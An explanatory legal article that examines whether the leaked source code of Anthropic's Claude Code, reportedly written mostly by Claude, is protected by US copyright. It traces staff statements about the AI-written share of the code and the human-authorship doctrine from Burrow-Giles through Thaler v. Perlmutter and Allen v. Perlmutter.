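# Whether Claude Code's AI-written source code is protected by copyright

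## The leak and the copyright questions it raised

Claude Code is a programming agent from Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude AI models. It runs on a user's computer, takes requests in ordinary language, and uses a Claude model to read files, write code and run commands. On 31 March 2026 Anthropic accidentally published the program's source code, and copies spread within hours. Anthropic sent copyright notices to GitHub, the main site where programmers share code, and GitHub took down many of the copies.

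The legal basis for those notices was doubtful. Anthropic's staff had said that Claude writes most or all of Claude Code, and in the United States copyright protects only what a human has authored. It is therefore unclear how much of the leaked code Anthropic holds copyright in, and what that copyright would let it stop.

### What leaked and what did not

Claude Code is written in TypeScript, a variant of JavaScript. Before each release, build software compresses the source into JavaScript, removing comments and replacing descriptive names with short codes. The result runs normally but is almost unreadable to people. Users download this version from npm, a public registry of software packages.

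Version 2.1.88 of Claude Code mistakenly included a source map, a debugging file that lets a programmer trace compressed code back to the readable original. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Accidentally Exposes Claude Code Source via npm Source Map File* (2026), the map pointed to a complete copy of the original code on Anthropic's cloud storage, where anyone could download it as a ZIP archive. Bun, the JavaScript software that Claude Code uses, generates source maps unless a developer switches them off.

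Chaofan Shou, a security researcher, found the file and announced it on X. The Hacker News (2026), a security news site, reported that it contained more than 512,000 lines of code in nearly 2,000 files; other outlets counted about 1,900 files. Within days, one copy on GitHub had 82,000 forks, which are copies users make under their own accounts.

Anthropic confirmed the leak the same day, and its spokesperson called it "a release packaging issue caused by human error, not a security breach" (Axios, *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code*, 2026). Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, blamed a manual step in the release process that he said the team should have automated better (ITPro, *There was a manual deploy step that should have been better automated*). A security researcher outside the company told Nolan (*Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool's source code*,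 2026) that somebody seemed to have taken a shortcut around the normal release safeguards, which Anthropic denied. In both accounts the leak was an accident, which matters legally.

The archive contained the harness, which is the software around the model. InfoQ describes roughly 40 tools, each with its own permission check, and a component of about 46,000 lines that handles calls to the model. The archive also included unreleased features, such as a mode in which the agent keeps working in the background while the user is idle, and system prompts, the standing instructions in plain English that the program sends to the model with a user's request. The Hacker News quotes a prompt that forbids the model to mention Anthropic's internal information when it contributes to other people's public projects.

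Nolan reported that the leak did not include the Claude models' weights, the numbers, set during training, that determine how a model responds. Anthropic said that it exposed no sensitive customer data or credentials.

Anyone could already download the compressed program and analyze it, so some observers thought the reaction to the leak was exaggerated. The leak also revealed the original names, the comments and the division of the program into files. A computer needs almost none of these, but a programmer has a good deal of freedom in choosing them, and copyright protects such choices more readily than it protects what a program does.

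### What copyright protects in a program

*17 U.S.C. §102. Subject matter of copyright*, part of the federal Copyright Act, protects "original works of authorship" as soon as they are fixed in a tangible form, such as a saved file. The author need not register the work, publish it or put a copyright notice on it.

Under that statute, software is a literary work, a category that covers nearly anything a person sets down in words, numbers or other symbols. The U.S. Copyright Office, the federal agency that registers copyrights, has its Literary Division examine computer programs. Source code therefore gets the same kind of protection as a novel or a manual, even if no one would call it literary in the everyday sense. The English prompts in the leaked archive are ordinary text, so they fit the category too.

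*17.14 Copyright Infringement—Originality*, a model jury instruction from the Ninth Circuit, treats a work as original if the author did not copy it from another work and contributed at least minimal creativity. The Ninth Circuit is the federal appeals court that covers California, where Anthropic has its headquarters. The bar for originality is low, but effort does not count towards it, so the code's length of half a million lines does not by itself qualify it for protection. A work that barely clears the bar gets "thin" copyright, which protects only against virtually identical copying.

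The U.S. Copyright Office's *What is Copyright?* describes an original work as one independently created by "a human author", though neither condition specifies that the author must be human. For nearly all of software's history, the word "human" made no difference because only people wrote programs.

Copyright also protects only a work's expression, the particular way an author sets down an idea, and not the idea itself. The Ninth Circuit's *17.4 Copyright—Subject Matter—Ideas and Expression* lists procedures, processes, systems and methods of operation among the things that nobody can copyright. The court's *17.1 Preliminary Instruction—Copyright* summarizes the distinction as one between the "how" of a work, which copyright can protect, and the "what", which it cannot.

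Claude Code's permission checks show the difference between a method and its expression. The rule that an agent must get approval before it runs a risky command is a method, and any competitor may build an agent that follows it. Anthropic's code for the rule can be expression, to the extent that whoever wrote it had a real choice about how to write it. If there was only one sensible way to write the code, copyright protects little of it.

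This line is hard to draw in software because a program's text exists to make a machine do something. Two lawyers, Gregg and Koustenis (2026), explain in *512,000 Lines, One Night, Zero Permission* that courts compare the structure, sequence and organization of two programs as well as their literal text. They add that the Supreme Court confirmed in *Google v. Oracle* (2021) that the functional elements of software get narrower protection. Copyright in a program therefore usually covers more than its exact wording but much less than its whole design.

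*17 U.S.C. §106. Exclusive rights in copyrighted works* lists the copyright owner's exclusive rights. For source code, the important ones are the rights to reproduce the work, to distribute copies to the public, and to prepare derivative works, which are new works based on the original, such as translations and adaptations. Someone who puts the leaked archive on a public GitHub page both reproduces and distributes it.

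Infringement means doing one of these things without permission. Under the Ninth Circuit's *17.5 Copyright Infringement—Elements—Ownership and Copying*, a claimant must prove that they own a valid copyright and that the defendant copied original expression from the work. Both must be more probably true than not, the ordinary civil standard. If the defendant does not admit copying, the claimant can point to both the defendant's access to the work and substantial similarity between the two works. The defendant can answer that the second work was created independently, or that the copying was fair use, a defence for purposes such as criticism, teaching and research.

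Both elements matter for AI-written code. A defendant can argue that the copyright is invalid because no human wrote the program. The defendant can also concede that some of the program is protected but argue that the copied part is not.

### Four questions in one dispute

Much of the commentary on the leak treated "does Anthropic have a copyright?" as a single question with a single answer. There are at least four:

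1. Is the code copyrightable, in whole or in part?
2. If some of it is, who owns that copyright?
3. Do verbatim copies of the leaked files infringe it?
4. Does a rewrite in another programming language infringe it?

Whether code is copyrightable depends on what people contributed to it, so the answer can vary from one file to the next. Freire (2026) argues in *AI Code Leak Exposes The Fault Lines Of Copyright* that Anthropic may still hold some copyright in Claude Code even if Claude wrote 90 percent of it, as is widely repeated. Human engineers may have written the rest, or made creative choices in selecting and arranging what Claude produced.

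O'Reilly's *Who Owns the Code Claude Wrote* distinguishes ownership, which depends on employment and contracts, from copyrightability. It also explains the work-for-hire doctrine, under which the law treats an employer as the author of what employees write as part of their jobs. The doctrine determines who holds a copyright but does not create one where there is no human authorship, so an employment contract cannot make code written only by a model copyrightable.

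For verbatim copies of the leaked files, the copying is hardly in dispute, and the argument is about whether the files contain anything protected. Within hours of the leak, a developer, Sigrid Jin, also used a rival company's AI to produce a Python rewrite called claw-code. The argument over a rewrite is about what it took from the original. Such a program may follow the original's structure closely without reproducing any of its lines, or it may take only the ideas.

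These questions are easy to confuse. *Anthropic Leaked Its Own Source Code and May Not Own It*, a post on the developer blog wshoffner.dev, says that public statements that Claude wrote about 90 percent of the program undermine "any claim of human authorship" over the code. That conclusion ignores the remaining tenth and anything that people did with Claude's output.

Professional commentators also made mistakes. Ball (2026), in *Anthropic Code Crisis Creates Copyright Contradiction*, writes that copyright stops applying once somebody changes the order of operations in code. This is too strong, because the owner's rights extend to derivative works and courts look at structure as well as wording. Jenkins (2026), in *The Claude Code leak that spurred 8,100 DMCA takedown notices*, suggests that claw-code is a derivative work because it probably lacks originality. But originality determines whether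 claw-code has its own copyright, while its status as a derivative work depends on how much of Claude Code's expression it contains. Freire rightly treats these as separate questions.

A hypothetical example shows how far the answers can differ. Suppose Claude wrote 900 lines of a 1,000-line file without any human contribution that the law would recognize, and an Anthropic employee wrote the other 100 by hand, with some creativity, as part of the job.

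Only the employee's 100 lines are copyrightable, and Anthropic owns the copyright in them because the employee wrote them at work. Somebody who posts the whole file online copies those lines and infringes unless a defence applies. Somebody who posts only Claude's 900 lines does not infringe. Anthropic also cannot stop somebody from reading the file and writing a Python program that does the same job, even though its copyright is valid, as long as the new program does not take the expression in the employee's 100 lines.

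Real files are harder to divide. An engineer may have altered a few words in each of Claude's functions, or chosen how a dozen of them fit together, and it is disputed how much of that counts as authorship. The other questions depend on whether anything in the code is copyrightable. If nothing is, there is no copyright to own, and neither a copy nor a rewrite can infringe. If something is, each of the other questions still needs its own answer.

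### A leak does not end copyright

Code can be publicly accessible without being in the public domain, the legal term for work that no copyright protects. Some people who shared the files may have assumed that code on the open internet is free to use. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright in General* states that copyright covers both published and unpublished works, so whether an accidental release counts as publication does not affect whether Anthropic holds a copyright.

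An owner cannot give up a copyright by mistake. Under the Ninth Circuit's *17.24 Copyright—Affirmative Defense—Abandonment*, anyone relying on abandonment must prove that the owner intended to surrender rights in the work and did something that showed that intention. Inaction is not enough. Anthropic's conduct suggests that it intended to keep its rights. It called the release an error on the day it happened, withdrew the version from npm and demanded the removal of copies. Even the researcher who doubted the company's account of its safeguards was describing carelessness, which does not amount to an intention to surrender rights.

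Under the Copyright Act of 1909, an author who published a work without a proper copyright notice lost the copyright, even without intending to. The Ninth Circuit distinguishes this involuntary forfeiture from abandonment and applies the notice rule only to cases under the 1909 Act, so the rule does not cover a program from 2026.

The accidental leak may help Anthropic against some defendants. Freire argues that a fair use defence is weaker where the code was never lawfully released and the copy competes with the original. But the leak could damage any claim to trade secret protection, which does not depend on human authorship.

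The leak did not change which parts of the code are protected by copyright. Any human expression in the files still belonged to its owner after the leak. Copyright had never prevented people from copying any parts that had no human author, but before the leak hardly anyone outside Anthropic had a readable version.

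## What Anthropic has said about who wrote Claude Code

The extent of Claude Code's copyright protection depends partly on what people at Anthropic did while making it. Most of the public evidence comes from Anthropic's own staff, who have often discussed it. Their recent figures for the share of code written by AI range from 80 to 100 percent, but they measure different things. Some cover one engineer's code, some the Claude Code team's and some the whole company's. Most cover the code people were adding at the time, not the whole program.

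### Statements before the leak

AI Productivity's *Claude Code's Lead Engineer Now Ships 10-30 PRs Daily, Writes Zero Code* reports that Claude Code wrote about 20 percent of its creator Boris Cherny's code in February 2025, 30 percent in May and 100 percent by November. WorkOS, a software company, puts the early share at 10 to 20 percent. Anthropic made Claude Code generally available in May 2025, according to Gergely Orosz's *How Claude Code is built* (2025), which is based on interviews with Cherny and another founding engineer. Cherny was presumably still typing most of his own code at that point.

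On 27 December, Willison (2025), a programmer who blogs about AI, quoted Cherny's tally of his work over the previous thirty days. It listed 259 pull requests (sets of proposed changes to a program), which added 40,000 lines and removed 38,000. Cherny said that "every single line was written by Claude Code + Opus 4.5", Opus 4.5 being the Claude model of the time. The tally covers one engineer for one month and doesn't include what he asked Claude for or how many of its drafts he rejected.

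In January 2026 Cherny extended the claim to his colleagues, writing on X that "pretty much 100% of our code" came from Claude. Cherny said his own share had been 100 percent for more than two months and that he did not make even small edits by hand. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Will Anthropic stop boasting its "100% vibe coded" computer programs* reproduces the post, and Nolan (2026) reported the claim on 29 January in *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100% of their code*. "Pretty much" leaves a remainder of unknown size, and "our" could mean the Claude Code team or the whole company.

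It probably meant the team. On a podcast from The Pragmatic Engineer (2026), published on 4 March, Cherny estimated that Claude Code wrote about 80 percent of the code at Anthropic on average, and again put his own share at 100 percent. A week later he told an audience at Station F, a start-up campus in Paris, that he had not written a line of code since November (Station F's *Boris Cherny, Anthropic* (2026)).

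ChatGPT Is Eating the World quotes Mike Krieger, whom it calls Anthropic's chief product officer, as going further: "Claude products and Claude code are being entirely written by Claude." It gives no date for the quote. Read literally, the statement covers every product the company sells. But "are being" describes current work, so it is weak evidence about code from early 2025. Because "code" is lowercase, "Claude code" might also mean Claude's code in general rather than the program.

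The figure commentators repeated most after the leak was 90 percent. In WorkOS's version, over 90 percent of the Claude Code team's code is "written with Claude Code". That phrase is broader than "written by Claude Code", since it also covers a function that an engineer half writes and has the agent finish.

### Statements since the leak

Anthropic's staff kept saying publicly that AI writes the company's code, even after the company started sending copyright notices. Edward Lee, the legal scholar behind ChatGPT Is Eating the World, had called it "a really bad idea" for any company to boast that AI wrote all its programs. beSpacific's *Vibe Coding Authorship* (2026), posted on 6 May, reports Lee's surprise at how publicly Anthropic was still doing so. It also quotes Cherny's broadest statement yet: "There's no more manually written code anywhere at the company". Cherny added that models write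 all of the company's SQL, the language programmers use to query databases.

This is hard to reconcile with what Anthropic published a month later. In a paper of 4 June, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of Anthropic said that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code merged into the company's codebase, as Fortune (2026) reported. Whalesbook's *Anthropic Flags Recursive AI Risks Amid IPO Filing* dates that figure to May 2026 and says the share was in the low single digits in early 2025. Stan (2026), in *Claude writes 80% of its code, calls for AI pause*, describes it as a share of production code. The figure for merged code covers only code the company accepted, so it excludes any drafts that engineers discarded.

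A paper with named authors deserves more weight than a remark on stage. If the paper's figure is right, Cherny was exaggerating in May, unless the remaining fifth was not typed but came from, for example, software that generates routine code.

Cherny stood by his account at a conference in June, saying "Claude Code, 100% written by Claude Code" and that he thought he had not written a line by hand in eight months (Fortune (2026)). Eight months before June is October, not November, so his count was approximate. The quoted statement is unusual because it describes the whole program. Taken literally, it conflicts with Cherny's own figures for early 2025, unless the team had since replaced all the code he typed then.

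Anthropic's more recent figure for Claude Code is lower. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the company published an account of how the team reviews code now that Claude writes roughly 90 percent of it.

Anthropic filed to go public on 26 October. A company can be liable to investors for false statements in a document like Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), so figures in it should be more carefully stated than figures in an interview. The French technology site LeMagIT headlined its report on the filing *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026), or "90% of Claude's code is now written by Claude", but "Claude's code" does not necessarily mean Claude Code.

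*Anthropic's IPO S1 defends fair use in acquiring & using training data* (ChatGPTIsEatingtheWorld, 2026) quotes the filing's statement that courts have not settled how some copyright doctrines apply to training AI models. That statement concerns other people's rights in the material Claude learned from, not whether Anthropic has rights in what Claude writes.

None of the figures published since the leak says which parts of version 2.1.88 people wrote.

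### What the percentages can and cannot show

If the 90 percent figure applies to all the leaked code, Claude wrote about 461,000 of the 512,000 lines and people wrote about 51,000, which would be a substantial program by itself. Lee similarly says of the stronger claims that it is unclear from the public statements whether AI generated all 512,000 lines.

But the 90 percent figure is for code the team writes now, and the leaked code was written over time. Claude Code existed by February 2025, about thirteen months before the leak. Cherny's claim to have written nothing by hand covers only about the last five of those months.

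Older code does not necessarily survive, though. In the thirty days that Cherny described in December, he removed almost as many lines as he added. At that pace, he alone would have removed more than 110,000 further lines by the end of March. Those could have included lines that people typed in early 2025 and lines that Claude had written the week before. He also did not say that all of this work was on Claude Code. The human-written share of the leaked code could therefore be well above or well below 10 percent.

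A large AI share also does not by itself mean that people have nearly stopped writing code, because a percentage does not show the amount of code. Anthropic's engineers were shipping roughly eight times as much code per quarter as before 2025, according to the June paper. If a fifth of that did not come from Claude, that fifth would be about 1.6 times an engineer's entire earlier output. That seems high, so it may include a lot of automatically generated code.

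A bigger problem is that all these figures measure who typed the code. Suppose two engineers each add a 500-line module to a program. One writes a detailed specification, decides how to divide up the module, rejects three of Claude's drafts and asks for specific changes to the fourth. The other types one sentence and accepts the first result. Both can truthfully say that Claude wrote 100 percent of the code, but the first engineer has a much better argument for being its author. Even Cherny, who says he makes no small edits by hand, could still be telling Claude to make each of them.

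Lee's blog describes Anthropic's programs as "100% vibe coded", meaning that AI wrote them. *Vibe Coding* (Michels, Abu Ghazaleh et al., 2026) uses the term more narrowly. Following Willison (2025), it excludes code that the developer has reviewed, tested and fully understood, even if a model wrote every line, because the model was then only a "typing assistant". Under that definition, Cherny's figures are not enough to tell whether Claude Code was vibe coded.

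Much of the evidence about how closely people supervised the work suggests that supervision was loose. According to Shibu (2026), in *The Man Behind Anthropic's Claude Code*, Cherny manages anywhere from a few hundred to tens of thousands of AI agents. Nobody can choose the wording of code that thousands of agents are writing at once. WorkOS says that he now writes automated loops that prompt Claude and work out what to build next. Cherny explained in Fortune's *Claude Code is writing all the code* (2026) that Claude agents also do much of the reviewing. In its October post, Anthropic said that nobody keeps a complete mental model of the codebase and described one pull request that went through more than fifty rounds of review overnight.

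Most of these accounts date from June 2026 or later, but the leaked code is from March. For the months before the leak, the best clue is Cherny's pace. In the January post, he said he had shipped 22 pull requests the day before and 27 the day before that. Over an eight-hour day, 27 pull requests is about one every 18 minutes. That is enough time to describe a change and look over the result, but not to work closely on a long piece of code. But many of the changes may have been tiny, and some may have taken days of thought beforehand.

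### How the statements could matter in a lawsuit

If Anthropic sued somebody for copying the leaked code, the defendant would almost certainly quote Cherny. Courts normally exclude hearsay, which is a statement made outside court and offered to prove that it is true. But under the Federal Rules of Evidence, a party can use a statement that its opponent's employee made about their work while employed there. Cherny's statements about how his team writes Claude Code fit that description well, since he is the head of Claude Code. The defendant would still have to show that Cherny really made them, which is easier with a recording or his own post than with a news story.

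A court would not give all these statements the same weight. Cherny knows first-hand whether he typed any code in December 2025. He is a less reliable source on other teams at Anthropic, and his claim about the whole company conflicts with Anthropic's own paper. Krieger's claim of "entirely" is even broader, and a court would find little in it to check.

Anthropic could also explain the statements or contradict them with other evidence. It could argue that its staff were promoting a product and rounding up. The 80 and 90 percent figures would support that argument, though it would be awkward for a company that sells Claude Code on its abilities. Anthropic could also accept the statements as true and say that "written by Claude" describes who produced the text, while copyright depends on who determined its expression. Cherny was describing how he works, and did not concede that the code has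 no human author.

The statements are mainly useful to a defendant as a reason to demand details about who wrote the code. Anthropic would have the burden of proof, and given the statement that the code was "100% written by Claude Code", a court is unlikely to assume human authorship of any particular file.

### Records that would show how the code was made

Programmers keep a version history, a log of every change to a program with its date, the account that submitted it and usually a short explanation. Anthropic's history would show which lines in version 2.1.88 date from before November 2025 and how much of the early code survived. It would be less useful for distinguishing code written by people from code written by Claude, because a change that Claude wrote and Cherny submitted may appear under Cherny's name unless the team labelled such changes.

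The explanations attached to code changes can be evidence of human work. Sena Evren, who wrote the article on code ownership that O'Reilly republished, gives the example of a message recording that the developer restructured Claude's design, rejected its first approach and rewrote the error handling from scratch. She contrasts this with "Add rate limiting module", which doesn't show who made the decisions.

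Evren also recommends keeping prompt logs and design documents. Claude Code keeps a history of its sessions, so the logs can show what an engineer asked for, what Claude produced and what the engineer then rejected or redirected. A design document helps most if it was written before the code, because it can show that a person settled the structure before Claude wrote anything. A court could use these records to go through the program file by file, which it could not do with a company-wide percentage.

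Anthropic holds nearly all of this material. The source map exposed the files from one release without their history, so people who downloaded the leaked code cannot reliably tell which lines a person typed. A defendant could get the records through discovery, the stage of a US lawsuit in which each side can require the other to hand over relevant documents.

The records could help either side. They might show engineers making detailed choices throughout the program, or thousands of short requests whose results somebody approved within minutes. If Anthropic did not keep them, it would have to prove human authorship mainly from its engineers' memories, which the defendant could challenge with Cherny's public statements.

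## The human authorship rule in United States law

The Copyright Act does not define "author", so courts and the Copyright Office have worked out the meaning case by case. Every court to rule on the question has said that an author must be human. Courts have said much less about how much a person must contribute when a machine produces the text or picture. A court would have to settle that before it could use Anthropic's records to decide who wrote what. No court appears to have applied the rule to AI-written software.

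### Burrow-Giles and Feist

The rule predates computers. In *Burrow-Giles v. Sarony* (1884), a printing company had copied a portrait of Oscar Wilde by the photographer Napoleon Sarony, and argued that a photograph has no human author because a machine makes it. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence Part 2* (2025), the Supreme Court defined an author as "he to whom anything owes its origin". The Court decided that this portrait owed its origin to Sarony, who had posed Wilde, arranged the costume and draperies, and drawn out the expression he wanted.

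People who want copyright in AI output often cite the case because using a camera did not stop Sarony from being an author. But the Court based its decision on choices Sarony himself had made, and it left open whether an ordinary photograph, taken without such choices, could be copyrighted.

*Feist v. Rural* (1991) set the modern test for originality. Rural, a telephone company, had listed its customers' names and numbers alphabetically, and a rival publisher copied many of the entries. The Supreme Court held that Rural's effort in collecting the entries was irrelevant and that an alphabetical list lacked even the "extremely low" level of creativity that copyright requires. It also held that copyright covers only the parts of a work that are original to the author. Under *Feist*, time spent writing prompts does not help establish copyright in the resulting code.

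Courts had rejected non-human authors well before anyone tried to register AI output. In *Urantia Foundation v. Maaherra* (1997), the Ninth Circuit considered a book said to contain messages from spiritual beings. The court required "some element of human creativity" and found it in how people had compiled the messages, so copyright protected the compilation but not the messages themselves. In *Kelley v. Chicago Park District* (2011), the Seventh Circuit denied copyright protection to a wildflower garden because natural forces had shaped it. In *Naruto v. Slater* (2018), the Ninth Circuit held that a monkey could not sue over photographs it had taken of itself.

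### Thaler v. Perlmutter

The leading case on AI began as a deliberate challenge to the rule. Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, built an AI system called the Creativity Machine, which generated a picture he titled *A Recent Entrance to Paradise*. In May 2019 he applied to register the copyright, naming the machine as the only author and himself as the owner. He described the picture as "Created autonomously by machine".

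The Copyright Office refused to register the picture because no human had created it. Thaler asked the Office twice to reconsider. Both times he agreed that the picture lacked traditional human authorship and argued that the law should not require any. After he sued, he said for the first time that he had instructed and directed the machine. The district court would not consider this claim because it contradicted what he had told the Office, and in 2023 the court ruled against him.

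On 18 March 2025 the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the refusal. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, Judge Patricia Millett (2025) relied first on the wording of the Copyright Act, much of which makes sense only if authors are people. Copyright belongs to the author as soon as the work exists, so an author must be able to own property. Copyright generally lasts for the author's life plus 70 years. Some rights pass to a widow, widower or children, a transfer needs a signature, and joint authors must intend to combine their contributions. Where the Act mentions machines, it treats them as tools that people own and use.

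Millett admitted that none of these provisions would settle the matter alone. An author need not have children, and in the nineteenth century married women were authors even though the law barred them from owning their copyrights. But she argued that the Act as a whole is best read as requiring a human author.

The Copyright Office asked in 1966 whether a computer was "merely being an assisting instrument" in the making of a work, and in 1973 it formally required works to have a human origin. Congress used the word "author" in the 1976 Act without redefining it, so Millett inferred that it had accepted the Office's meaning. She also cited a commission that Congress had set up to study new technology, which concluded in 1978 that a computer is an inert instrument, like a camera or a typewriter, and does only what somebody directs it to do.

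That description fits the computers of 1978 better than it fits Claude Code. The commission could assume that whatever a computer produced had come from a person, but in a case about AI-written code, the parties would dispute that assumption.

Thaler's best counterargument was that the work-for-hire doctrine already lets companies be authors. Millett answered that under the Act an employer is only "considered" the author, and she read this as giving the employer the rights in a work that a human first created. Thaler also argued that the rule would discourage people from making things with AI. Millett replied that they could still claim rights in works they made with its help, and that any remaining problem was for Congress to solve.

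### What the ruling left open

The decision covers a work whose only claimed author is a machine. It does not settle what happens when a person claims to have written part of a work, or to have created all of it by using AI. Thaler eventually argued that he was the author because he had made and used the Creativity Machine, but the court did not decide this because it held that he had raised it too late. Millett wrote that disagreements over how much AI may contribute before a person stops being the author were "neither here nor there" in this case.

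Millett wrote that the rule does not prevent copyright in works made by or with the assistance of AI, so long as the author is a human, namely "the person who created, operated, or used artificial intelligence". In context, she was identifying who could be an author, and she left open what that person must do to become one. A lawyer for a company in Anthropic's position could still quote the passage as if operating the AI were enough.

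The court also declined to decide whether the Constitution itself requires a human author. If it does not, Congress could extend copyright to AI output by changing the Act.

A comment on Wolters Kluwer's *Thaler v. Perlmutter* page welcomes the decision but predicts that it will have little practical effect. That seems right, because hardly anyone who wants a copyright will name a machine as the sole author, and Anthropic has no reason to do so.

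Thaler asked all the D.C. Circuit's active judges to rehear the case, but none of them requested a vote on it, according to the court's order of 12 May in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025). The Supreme Court declined to hear the case on 2 March 2026, as Mills reported in *Supreme Court Lets Stand Ruling That Bars AI Copyright* (2026). A summary published with that article wrongly states that the Supreme Court affirmed the human authorship rule.

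The Supreme Court's refusal to hear *Thaler* left the D.C. Circuit's decision in force but did not make it a national rule. The Court said in *United States v. Carver* (1923) that a refusal expresses no opinion on the merits. It takes only a small fraction of the cases it is asked to hear. Four of the nine justices must vote to hear a case, and the Court normally gives no reasons when it declines. The justices may decline to review a ruling they think is wrong, perhaps because the appeals courts do not yet disagree with one another or because a better case may come along.

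A federal court in California must follow Ninth Circuit precedent, not *Thaler*. Millett wrote that the Ninth Circuit had "strongly implied" that authors must be human, while the Seventh Circuit had "squarely held" it. A California court would very probably reach the same result as *Thaler* for a work made entirely by a machine, but it would have little appellate guidance from anywhere on works made by people and machines together.

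### Why the Copyright Office treats prompts as ideas

The U.S. Copyright Office's report of 29 January 2025, written after it received more than 10,000 public comments, gives the most detailed official answer for works that mix human and AI-generated material. The Office's *Copyright Office Releases Part 2 of Artificial Intelligence Report* (2025) summarizes the test as whether a human "determined sufficient expressive elements" of the output. The Office concluded that prompts alone did not meet this test with the technology then generally available.

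The report's argument starts with commissioned work, in which a customer tells an artist what to paint. The customer supplies ideas, which copyright does not protect, and the artist who turns them into a picture is the author. In *Community for Creative Non-Violence v. Reid* (1989), a dispute over a sculpture, the Supreme Court described the author as the person who translates an idea into "a fixed, tangible expression".

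A person can be the author of a work without physically producing it. In *Andrien v. Southern Ocean County Chamber of Commerce* (1991), a man had a printer rescale and combine a set of maps under his detailed directions. The Third Circuit held that he could be the author because the printer had only carried out his instructions mechanically. The Copyright Office therefore asks whether an AI system only transcribes what the user has already expressed or determines expressive elements itself.

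To test this, the Office asked Google's Gemini for a picture of a cat in glasses and a robe, reading the Sunday newspaper and smoking a pipe. The prompt also specified the weather, the lighting and the framing. Gemini included the glasses and the pipe but left out the detailed wood that the Office had requested. The prompt did not specify the cat's breed, colouring or pose, so Gemini supplied them, and it added a human hand holding the newspaper. When the Office ran the same prompt again, Gemini produced a very different cat.

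The details that the prompt left open support the Office's position better than the fact that a second image showed a different cat. Some systems let users fix the seed, the number that starts the process, and then produce nearly the same image every time, but the user still has not chosen the cat's breed. The Office itself says that protection depends on the degree of human control, not on whether the user can predict the outcome.

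The Office takes the same view of repeated prompting. It compares revising a prompt to rolling the dice again, because the user gets more outputs to choose from but no more control over any of them. Some commenters had argued that a user becomes the author by accepting an output, as a painter accepts an accidental splash. The Office replied that Jackson Pollock chose his colours, layers and textures and moved his own body to apply the paint, whereas somebody who picks a finished output has made none of those decisions.

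The law professors Pamela Samuelson, Christopher Jon Sprigman and Matthew Sag disagreed. They told the Office that a person who gives an AI enough detail for the output to reflect their original conception should count as its author. The Office accepts that prompts might one day give users enough control to count as authors, so the two sides disagree partly about what the systems of 2025 could do.

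The report's examples are also mostly pictures. Several commenters argued that the AI does the interpretation needed to turn words into an image. This argument is weaker in programming, where both the prompt and the output are text.

Courts do not have to adopt the report. Since *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), federal judges have had to decide for themselves what a statute means, although they can still find an agency's reasoning persuasive.

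### Human contributions that the Office accepts

Using AI as an aid does not affect copyright in what a person writes. Somebody who asks a model for an outline and then writes the book alone is the author of the book. If the finished work contains AI output, the Copyright Office accepts claims to three kinds of human contribution.

A person's own work may remain visible in what an AI system makes from it, but supplying that work does not guarantee registration. The artist Kris Kashtanova drew a mask with roses by hand and had an AI system turn the drawing into a realistic three-dimensional image. The Copyright Office registered the image, but only for the human drawing that was "clearly perceptible" in it and separable from the rest. The Office refused to register *Suryast*, which an AI system made by applying the style of Van Gogh's *The Starry Night* to the applicant's photograph.

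Copyright can also cover a person's creative selection and arrangement of AI-generated material. HHR Art Law's *Copyright Office Issues Second Report on Generative AI* (2025) quotes the Office as saying that when a person modifies AI output, copyright extends to what the person contributed and not to "the underlying AI-generated content itself".

Midjourney, an image generator, lets users select part of an image and regenerate it with a new prompt. According to the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2025), the Office believes that some works made this way will be original enough to protect. This is hard to distinguish clearly from the repeated prompting that the Office rejects, since the user is still typing prompts. The difference seems to be that, when regenerating a selected part, the user decides what stays and where each change goes.

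The Office can register the human-authored parts of a work and exclude the rest, as it did with Kashtanova's comic book *Zarya of the Dawn*. Kashtanova wrote the story and made the pictures with Midjourney, using "hundreds or thousands of descriptive prompts". The Office registered the book, then reopened the case after learning how Kashtanova had made the pictures. In February 2023 it replaced the registration with a narrower one that covered the text and the selection and arrangement of the pictures and text on each page, but not the pictures themselves.

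Under that decision, Kashtanova's copyright covers the comic's text and layout but not the individual pictures, however long they took to get right. Reprinting the whole comic would therefore copy material Kashtanova owns, while printing a single picture on a T-shirt would not. The Office allowed that Kashtanova's own edits to individual pictures could count as human authorship.

Registrations of this kind have become common. The Copyright Office had registered hundreds of works containing AI-generated material by January 2025, and a year later it told a court that it had registered thousands made using AI.

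### Allen v. Perlmutter

*Allen v. Perlmutter*, a case in the federal district court in Colorado, raises the question that Thaler raised too late. Jason Allen used Midjourney to make *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*, which won a prize at a state fair in 2022, and he claims to be its author. He says he entered prompts at least 624 times. Midjourney returned four images each time, so he had about 2,500 to choose from. He picked one, had Midjourney produce variations of it, and chose one of those. He then retouched it in Photoshop and enlarged it.

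The Office offered to consider registering Allen's own changes if he excluded the image Midjourney generated. He refused, the Office rejected his application, and he sued in September 2024. According to the Artificial Inventor Project's *Allen v Perlmutter*, he asked for judgment in his favour in August 2025. Professor Edward Lee, who later warned companies against boasting that AI wrote their programs, filed a brief supporting Allen the next month.

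Allen compares Midjourney to Sarony's camera. He argues that an author need not make a work physically and that he chose the picture's scene, elements and tone. He says he refined the idea more than 600 times until the result matched his conception. He also argues that the parts he did not plan should not matter, because copyright has long protected lucky accidents. He relies on *Alfred Bell v. Catalda* (1951), in which an appeals court suggested that an engraver startled by a clap of thunder could adopt the resulting slip as his own. He accuses the Office of turning remarks its head made in 1965 into a new legal requirement.

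The U.S. Copyright Office's *Defendants' Response to Plaintiff's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), filed on 16 January, replies that Sarony arranged what was in front of the camera, whereas Allen described a picture and let Midjourney decide how to draw it. It argues that the engraver in the thunderclap example was adopting a slip of his own hand, and that nobody can become the author of expression that came from something else by approving of it. Allen had conceded that picking up a shell on a beach may not make somebody its owner.

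Much of the brief is about how Midjourney works. In its documentation, Midjourney discouraged long, detailed prompts and warned users that asking for a party with "no cake" would probably produce a cake. The prompt "celadon owl pitcher" produced twelve green owl-shaped jugs that differed in shape, shade and eye colour. The Office could not compare Allen's picture with his prompts in the same way because he would not disclose them, saying that doing so could be like explaining a magic trick.

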